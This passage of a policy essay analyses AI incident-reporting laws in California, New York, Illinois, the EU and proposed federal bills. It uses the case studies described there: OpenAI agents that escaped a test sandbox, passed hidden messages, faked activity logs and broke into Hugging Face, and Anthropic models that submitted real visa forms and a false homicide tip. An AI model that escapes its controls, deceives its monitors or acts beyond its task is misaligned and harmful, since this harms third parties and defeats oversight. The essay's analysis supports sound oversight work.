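| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $3 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

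Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms the Illinois reporting deadline and both recipients of the reports, and Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the maximum fine. As in the other two states, the fines apply to large developers. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and members of the public cannot sue under it.

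When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose a company's engineers find strong evidence of a critical safety incident on day 2 and the company confirms it on day 12. New York's 72 hours would run from day 2, when the company had enough facts for a reasonable belief, so the report would be due on day 5. California's 15 days run from discovery. If the company could treat confirmation as discovery, its California report would be due on day 27, 22 days after the New York report, even though the two periods differ by only 12 days.

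The states' 24-hour rule requires a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The rule gives less warning than this suggests, because an event usually counts as a critical safety incident only once somebody has been hurt. A developer that lost control of a model could therefore foresee an injury but have no duty to report under this rule until the injury happened, unless the model's deception qualified as a critical safety incident.

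A report can also be very short. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Updates are optional in all three states, but signatories to the EU Code commit to updating an unresolved report at least every four weeks and sending a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. Required updates work better with a short deadline, because a company will rarely understand a complicated failure within three days.

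California's Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The Institute for Law & AI objects that the office cannot share them with other developers whose models may have the same weakness, and that SB 53 does not let it require a technical investigation or a follow-up report. New York's office has more freedom, since it can share reports with other government bodies at its discretion and consider new rules that require more information after an incident. The public will see only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

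A company with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million in the EU, but at most $1 million per violation in California. Such a company might worry more about bad publicity or a lawsuit than about the California fine, but neither would happen unless somebody found out about the incident.

### Duties that start before an incident

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers, even when there has been no incident, to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and give the office in writing. New York requires its own office to agree to any other schedule.

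These summaries could reveal a danger that pre-release reports would miss, but the Institute for Law & AI warns that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing the risk less thoroughly. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to follow a safety framework that covers risk from internal use. However, each developer writes its own framework and can commit to little in it.

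As the institute notes, California's law also does not authorise officials to share the summaries with other bodies, whereas New York's explicitly does. If a summary described a model that could attack power grids, California might have no clear authority under SB 53 to pass the summary to the federal agencies that protect the grids.

The institute would replace the summaries with quarterly risk reports that cover each kind of catastrophic risk and automated AI research. Developers would have to include any finding that a model had reached, or would probably soon reach, a dangerous capability. If a risk rose well above the level they had last reported, they would have to tell the state within 24 hours. This would connect the reporting rules to capability evaluations, which at present can reveal a dangerous capability without creating a duty to report it under the incident rules.

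No general federal law requires AI companies to disclose dangerous incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Other laws cover leaks of personal data. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly if no data leaked and neither investors nor consumers suffered harm.

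Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. The bill would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, as well as security breaches and safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would decide which models to cover and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. It would also have to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours.

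In the earlier lead-time example, a developer took 15 days to report a new capability. Moran's bill would save eight of those days. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter but would save none, because it starts with an incident rather than a test result. However, the bill shares a weakness with California's summaries, because a developer cannot report a capability it has not looked for. Unless a law also requires testing, a company that tests less will have less to report.

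Two other House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a wider proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, on 4 June. It would require reports of critical safety incidents and block state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Cato Institute says CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would brief Congress on companies' reports of catastrophic risks and incidents and suggest changes to the definitions.

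Obernolte and Trahan also introduced the FRONTIER Act, which RadarFirst describes as a move towards more concrete expectations for transparency, independent evaluation and the reporting of serious incidents. The post *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the bill would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and that the sponsor's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws. The post warns that the bill does not tie this override to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the ban on state rules could survive, and developers might not have to follow either set of rules.

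The states have taken a less drastic approach to allowing for a federal rule. Their officials can let developers comply with a federal reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. In New York, developers using the federal standard would still have to send the state copies of their reports. A single federal rule would spare companies from working out which definition and deadline applied in each state, but it would improve early warning only if its event threshold were lower than the states' current one.

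### Do narrow rules produce enough evidence?

One argument for narrow rules is that they can pass. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 110 to 0 in the Illinois House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around laws that require developers to write and publish safety frameworks.

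The Reason Foundation also argues that disclosure laws let legislators learn before they impose technical rules, since researchers still lack agreed standards for dangerous AI behaviour. It says a high compute threshold exempts small companies, and using the same threshold in every state prevents a patchwork of rules. Michigan's proposed law, by contrast, has no compute threshold and would cover any entity that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

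The foundation also worries that quarterly summaries may become routine paperwork that companies file even when nothing has changed and that officials do not analyse. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues support SB 53 but also say that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Under its event threshold, California could receive no incident reports in a year when nobody dies or is injured and no developer decides that a model's deception has materially increased catastrophic risk. The state's annual summary would look the same whether the industry had been safe or had lost control of several models without hurting anyone. Researchers who study incident reporting often use a broader test. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define incidents as events that "did or could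 have caused harm".

New York originally had a rule of that kind. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* says the first version gave developers 72 hours to report events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including unauthorised access to its weights or autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. The maximum fines were $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final law kept the 72-hour deadline but adopted California's definition and cut both fines by 90 per cent. The amendment also narrowed the group of large developers by defining them by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

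New York's change made reporting rules more consistent between the states, which has some value, but it removed a good deal of early warning. The first version would have given a company three days to report stolen model weights. Now a company doesn't have to report the theft until it contributes to an injury or a catastrophe, and by then the thief may have had the model for months.

Most arguments for narrow rules support limiting which developers must report, not which events they must report. Small companies would be no worse off if the few developers above 10^26 FLOP had to report stolen weights. The burden on those developers would not be heavy if a report still needed only a date, a reason and a plain description. A better argument for limiting the events is that vague rules could lead companies either to report everything or to find reasons to report nothing. The Institute for Law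 & AI answers this by proposing that developers report events they can observe, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model circumventing its controls, whether or not those events cause harm.

Reporting would still depend on companies being willing to look for incidents and admit to them. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports easier to file and setting standards for their contents. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that California require companies to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they cannot avoid their duty to report by not looking. For the EU, it suggests treating companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, much as aviation regulators protect people who report mistakes. Such protection would encourage honesty about accidents, but regulators would have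 to limit it so that reckless developers could not escape punishment by reporting.

California has begun to reconsider its reporting threshold. Governor Newsom acted in September amid alarm over rogue AI incidents (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The state's Executive Order N-9-26 calls for a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The recommendations published in November include wider incident reporting and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

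On 1 December Newsom said he would issue another order the following week to help agencies prepare for the resulting bills (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he intends to put "full incident reporting" into law. SB 53's four definitions remain in force until the legislature acts. New York and Illinois will start using nearly identical definitions on 1 January.

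## The 2026 Hugging Face breach as a test of the rules

SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. It ran them as agents in a test environment without direct internet access, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks so that it could measure their full ability. The agents escaped the environment, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke into its systems to get them. About 700 agents took part.

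Nobody had told the agents to attack a real company. They copied private source code and reached five customer datasets, but nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the models it hosts for the public.

### From the first signs to disclosure

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, but those for Hugging Face's response come from its own *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

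| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write a file to an internal OpenAI software service, the first known case |
| 12–13 May | Agents start using the service to leave each other messages |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet through the service; at about this time, an internal team notices disallowed access |
| 27 June | A security monitor raises an alert; staff trace the activity to a hacking evaluation, but on-call responders advise that it need not stop |
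| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have gained administrator control of the service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, having detected and stopped the intrusion that week, discloses it and says it has told law enforcement |
| 19 July | A monitor alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own network, and staff begin stopping the tests |
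| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role to the public |

Hugging Face knew by 16 July that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not whose model the system used. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The two companies linked the attack to OpenAI on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI server name during its investigation.

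The delay mattered because the agents were still active. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's research network regained administrator access and used it to spread further. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down most of the research model's family, and it stopped training the model two days later.

OpenAI (2026) said in its first public account that its security team had discovered the activity internally. California later claimed in a lawsuit that OpenAI learned it had lost control only after hearing from Hugging Face. The technical report supports part of each version. OpenAI's own monitor raised the alert on 19 July, but the company needed information from Hugging Face to confirm what its agents had done outside.

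OpenAI also told authorities, though it is less clear when. A spokesperson said in July that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government bodies. OpenAI notified the European Union's AI Office as well.

### Was the breach reportable in California?

At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. This is plainly correct for three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, because they require injury or catastrophic harm and the breach caused neither.

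The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer, does not require an injury. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the statute's wording, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which is a narrower exclusion than KQED describes.

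*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that the exclusion arguably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. OpenAI wanted the models to defeat the targets in the test but expected its own controls to hold, so a developer's lawyer would have a weak argument that anyone who asks a model to defeat security controls, with its safeguards off, is inviting this sort of behaviour. The argument is weaker still for the events of May, some of which happened in ordinary training runs, including one in which an agent was trying to complete a spreadsheet.

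The breach also has to involve deceptive techniques aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In August, an independent report by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes this element considerably easier to meet.

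The hardest element is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think a breach with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm the law describes. But the breach combined an autonomous cyberattack with an escape from the developer's control, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes both, though on a larger scale. The law sets no baseline for measuring the increase, so officials could reasonably have decided either way.

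Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible, but only because of that one vague phrase. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a company to judge the risk before it reports, even though officials need the report to make their own assessment.

If the duty had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by 4 August, 15 days after it made the connection. By then it had published far more than the short statement SB 53 requires, so the public lost little in this case. The greater danger is that a company stays silent after a similar breach, especially if the victim cannot tell whose model attacked it.

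New York and Illinois will have the same uncertainty from January because they copied California's definition. New York's original rule, which covered autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, would have fit the breach much better.

A federal bill aimed at this kind of danger might also not require a report of the breach. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced on 23 July, citing the breach as an example. The draft was dated 13 July, before anyone outside the two companies knew about the attack. The bill would require reports of a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, but only for events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". That exclusion is broader than California's and would probably apply to a hacking evaluation.

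### Why Europe heard about it

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's breach was reportable under the EU's AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The case for reporting an attack on data rests largely on two non-binding documents, the Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice.

Whether the Act applies to unreleased models is also uncertain. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, became generally available on 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If the unreleased research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that it did not have to report. Yet the research model did most of the damage, so if the duty to report depended on the released model also being involved, it would apply only by chance.

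If the Code's five-day period for reporting cybersecurity breaches began when OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, OpenAI's report was due on 25 July, about a week before the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

European officials received a notice that California's law may not have required. However, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate, but they agreed to examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July and not to assess how well the company had responded. Their investigation therefore left out May, when OpenAI staff first saw agents using the internet without permission.

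### Which signal could have prevented it?

None of the rules in force clearly required OpenAI to tell a government about the events before 11 July. The federal testing scheme under Executive Order 14409 was voluntary, unfinished and meant for models nearing release. OpenAI's own capability triggers depended on test results, but the agents did the damage during the test. The takeover of 5 July was the event most likely to have required an earlier report, since it might have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code. That is uncertain because the agents had taken over OpenAI's own system and GPT-5.6 Sol was not yet on general release.

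Suppose a law had required developers to report whenever their agents reached the internet without permission or took over an internal system. The date of the report would have depended on the signal and the reporting clock:

| Signal | Report due after 72 hours | After 5 days | After 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May, disallowed internet access | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June, security alert | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
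| 5 July, takeover of an internal service | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |

Under California's 15-day deadline, only the May signal would have led to a report before the attack on 11 July. New York's 72-hour deadline would have produced reports of all three signals in time, but the report of the July takeover would have arrived just three days before the breach. Arnold and Llerena suggest that many events like this one could have more relaxed deadlines. That would be reasonable for a full account written afterwards, but here a short first notice would have had to come quickly to be useful as a warning.

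The May signal left the most time to act, 46 days, but was the easiest to dismiss. OpenAI has found no evidence linking the agents' internet use that day to the later breach, and their task was unrelated to hacking. But the research agents that set up a new message system in July had been in training while the first one existed. They may have learned the habit during that training, although the timing alone does not prove it. If they did, acting in May could have prevented more than one bad test run.

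SB 53's regular summaries of risk from internal use might have offered another route. A summary at the end of June could have described what happened in May, but only if the people preparing it knew about it. OpenAI admits in its report that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, even though another team had seen them in May. For the lead-time condition, this means that OpenAI had detected the problem but the information had not reached the people who could act on it.

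A stop rule inside OpenAI would have been faster than any report to a government. If a written rule had required staff to halt an evaluation whenever agents crossed its boundaries, the alert of 27 June would have stopped the run two weeks before the attack. A false alarm would have meant a few days of lost testing. OpenAI showed that it could act quickly on 19 July, when its staff began stopping the evaluations less than six hours after a later alert.

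A good trigger for stopping tests also needs conditions for restarting them, such as proof that agents cannot escape the repaired environment. On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised service offline and made repairs, but it resumed testing two days later, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It is now writing escalation triggers based on severity and thresholds for intervening during training. It also plans to clarify who has the authority to pause an activity and to approve restarting it. These changes would be useful, but OpenAI can rewrite these rules, just as it can rewrite its capability thresholds.

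### The bill Newsom vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier, vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". It would have required frontier companies to undergo a yearly outside audit, maintain a way to shut down their models, and assess whether their products could cause mass death or cripple infrastructure. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have put state AI policy about two years ahead.

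Even if Wiener is right about the coverage of SB 1047, the bill might not have prevented the attack. The agents used previously unknown flaws in the test environment, which an auditor could easily have missed. A yearly audit would also have had to fall in the right few weeks to catch the agents' behaviour. A compulsory shutdown switch would have added little, because OpenAI could already stop its tests and had judged in June that it did not need to. The best argument for the bill is that an auditor might have noticed earlier that OpenAI had no clear rule for when to stop a test.

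In his veto message for SB 1047, Governor Newsom warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by looking only at the largest and most expensive models. That objection does not fit this case well, because the models came from one of the largest developers. His office answered the new criticism by pointing to SB 53, which it said California designed to be updated as threats change. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna still wants federal regulation instead.

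### Proposals to change SB 53

The Office of Emergency Services defended the current law by saying that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This limit is sensible because an AI company whose payroll system is hacked has the same problem as any other employer, and a safety office would learn little from a report. In the Hugging Face breach, however, an AI company's models carried out the attack. A rule could distinguish the two cases by requiring a report only when a developer's own model enters another organization's systems without permission.

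OpenAI itself asked for something close to this on 21 August, when it called on California to amend SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor models in training or evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information, according to the request quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI also wanted stronger security throughout a model's development.

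The word "could" means the proposal would apply without waiting for harm. It might have covered the events of May, when agents used Hugging Face users' credentials. But the quoted request is for monitoring, which helps a government only if the company must also report what it finds. The part about third parties would not have covered the 5 July takeover, which affected OpenAI's own network.

Fortune (2026) cites an expert who thought the request might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Monitoring every training run would be harder for a small company to afford. If the duty applied only to companies above SB 53's revenue threshold, most small companies would be exempt.

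The legislature has not yet changed SB 53's definitions, either at OpenAI's request or in response to Newsom's September order.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

Because the breach did not clearly break a reporting rule, officials turned to general consumer and nuisance law. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, and a coalition of state attorneys general demanded information. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

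The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's technical report supports the claim about missed signs, but the company says it understood their importance only afterwards.

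According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Some of the others may have been trivial, but California learned of them through an investigation that began after the breach, and the complaint says OpenAI still refuses to provide details of them all.

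The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. The court might count violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled, but an order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more than the penalties.

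OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It pointed to the detailed reports it had published and said it would continue to work with Bonta's office. Its complaint about unequal treatment has some force, because a company that discloses an incident gives prosecutors evidence that a silent competitor does not. A reporting duty that applied to every frontier developer would reduce that disadvantage, whereas a court order would bind only OpenAI.

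## Lowering the threshold to near misses and control incidents

A reporting duty for every frontier developer would need a definition of a reportable event that does not depend on somebody getting hurt. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published one on 16 October 2026 in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

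### Incidents without outside harm

Under the guidance, a control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. These policies can be explicit or implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If a hacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies do not treat the agent's behaviour as the primary cause. A control incident can happen during development, evaluation or use.

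A near miss is an event that posed a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one. For example, if an agent tried to leave its test environment and only the last of several barriers stopped it, the developer would probably have a near miss to record.

A control incident may or may not affect anyone outside the company. The agencies explain that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An agent might move machinery, make payments or contact outsiders without permission, and none of these has to involve a hacked computer. There is also a practical reason to leave harm out of the definition: whether an escaped agent hurts anyone depends largely on what it finds outside, so harm is a poor measure of whether the developer's controls work.

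This is a much lower event threshold than SB 53's. The agents' takeover of an internal OpenAI service before the Hugging Face breach would almost certainly meet it. The threshold also avoids SB 53's vague test of "materially increased catastrophic risk", although "significant" is still open to some interpretation. The agencies advise companies to set their own criteria and severity scores, but list severity scoring as an area for future work, so two companies could grade the same event differently.

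The agencies have described the threshold in two ways. In a press release on 20 October, the NSA (2026) described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that read only the release might conclude that agents taking over its own servers did not count as a control incident. The difference has no legal effect while the practices are voluntary, but a legislature that copied the release's wording could partly restore the harm requirement.

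### Keeping evidence and restarting safely

An agent may take thousands of steps before anyone notices a problem, so investigators need a record that the agent could not have altered. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the agencies recommend developers preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. The advice on logs is especially relevant because OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs in July.

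Detailed standards for this work are still to come. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from 2 November, lists monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing incident information among the areas for future work. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents.

The guidance also includes if-then rules for stopping an agent. Developers should write a control policy that sets out the intended response to each defined scenario, and build systems that can enforce it automatically. They should be able to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly after an incident or near miss. Before activity resumes, they should verify that containment works and strengthen it.

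According to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), the agencies want senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. This would slow some decisions, and while a delay is reasonable before restarting a project, it is dangerous when one needs to be stopped. A company could avoid the problem by letting any on-call engineer stop a test and requiring an executive to approve restarting it.

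### The White House demand for immediate disclosure

The guidance includes a practice called "Notify Government", but following it is voluntary. The NSA says only that the agencies "strongly encourage" adoption.

A week earlier, after Anthropic disclosed several incidents on 9 October, the White House's AI task force had used firmer language, telling developers to report such events "immediately" and repair any damage without delay. Hoefer reports that at its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to work out how laboratories should alert the federal government to breaches, hacks and similar events.

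The demand covers more kinds of event than the guidance, including jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safeguards. However, the task force's statement does not create a legal duty. It sets no penalty and does not define "immediately" or specify when that period starts. The deadlines that six companies accepted on 3 December were for safety teams, auditors, technical controls and board reviews. News accounts of that agreement do not describe a finished reporting process or a deadline for one.

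### Three clocks in Anthropic's disclosures

One of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports one application in May and 19 in August. All 20 were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. It said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

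In a separate test on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The model posed as a possible witness and asked the police to contact it.

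The visa applications fit the definition of a control incident well, because the model left the practice environment that defined its task. The police tip is harder to classify, because Anthropic could say it had directed the model to perform tasks on web pages and had never prohibited it from using forms. But the definition covers implicit limits, and few people would read an instruction to try out websites as permission to invent evidence in a murder case. Neither episode seems to meet SB 53's definition, since nobody was hurt and the models were not deceiving Anthropic to undermine its oversight.

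Luck and other people's precautions did much to prevent harm. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. A more plausible tip might have led detectives to investigate an innocent person, although Anthropic's controls would have failed in the same way.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. Most of that time passed before the company knew there was anything to report, as becomes clear when the delay is split into three clocks:

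| Clock | In the Philadelphia case | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence to detection | 18 July to late September, about nine to eleven weeks | Better monitoring and regular reviews of what agents send to outside sites |
| Detection to report | Late September to early October, less than three weeks | A legal deadline and a known contact |
| Report to response | Little left for police to do, since the tip had already gone to spam | A recipient with the staff, authority and a plan to act |

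A 72-hour reporting deadline would have saved about two weeks at most. Even the immediate disclosure that the White House demanded would not have shortened the detection delay.

Slow detection can also let the same failure happen again. At least two months passed between the visa application in May and the ones in August. If Anthropic had noticed the first application and repaired the test, it could probably have prevented the other 19.

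In response, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", according to Bot Mutiny. This is a good example of a restart condition, though Anthropic itself decides when the condition is met.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

Several places had reporting laws before the incidents of 2026, yet the public learned of those incidents through independent research, government testers, and disclosures by AI companies and their victims. GovAI takes this as evidence of gaps in the laws. In September it made seven recommendations to policymakers:

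1. Make developers report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early, candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which protect those who report from some penalties.
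7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The federal guidance addresses many of the same issues, but GovAI wants governments to make reporting compulsory. GovAI's proposals on near misses and internal use would change which events trigger reporting under laws such as SB 53. Tracing an AI agent to the company responsible would speed up detection because a victim could contact that company, which Hugging Face could not do at first in July. Independent investigations and compulsory repairs would affect the third clock, where current rules are weakest.

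The recommendations partly depend on each other. An investigator who arrives two months after an incident can do little if the company has deleted its logs, so the duty to preserve data has to apply before anyone knows an incident has happened. Storing complete records of every agent would be expensive, and the records might contain users' private data. A law could require full logs for a few months and longer storage for anything a monitor has flagged. If detection takes as long as it did in Philadelphia, a retention period of 30 days would be much too short.

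### Why pilots report their mistakes

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compared the systems by purpose, who sends and receives the reports, the type of incident, how close it came to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, how anonymous reporters are, and what happens afterwards.

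A reporting system can help an industry learn from failures or hold people responsible for them, and the choice of purpose affects most other design choices. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely serve both purposes, because the two tend to require opposite designs. People will not volunteer their mistakes to a regulator that may fine them, so a government that wants both may need separate systems.

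Aviation adopted this separation after a crash in 1974. A TWA crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

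The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US flying, set up a national reporting programme the following year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes details that identify reporters before it shares their reports. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

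This arrangement worked for near misses because it gave the person who knew about the mistake a reason to describe it. The FAA waived some penalties in return for information it would not otherwise have had. Many crews also fly the same routes and aircraft, so correcting one confusing procedure can protect all of them.

Aviation collects reports from other groups as well as pilots. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes, including ones for flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers. They also cite a study that estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one main system, but staff of the FAA's air traffic organization supplied 7 per cent of all reports and added information to another 7 per cent.

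A reporting system for AI incidents could copy this by taking reports from employees, cloud providers and affected websites as well as developers. The federal guidance takes a small step in that direction by advising developers to create channels for outsiders to report incidents to them. Independent databases of AI incidents already take reports from the public, but Wei and Heim found that these databases often lack the information needed to learn from incidents and have too little support from industry.

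The comparison with aviation has limits. A controller or another crew may see a pilot's mistake, but an AI agent's misbehaviour inside a company may be visible only in that company's logs. AI developers are also few enough that competitors could often guess who wrote an anonymous report.

It is less clear who could fill NASA's role. NIST is a possible choice because it does not fine developers, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which took two of Anthropic's models offline in June. The guidance also sets up channels for sharing reports with the NSA and CISA. A developer might reasonably worry about where a candid report would end up.

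### Would near misses produce too many reports?

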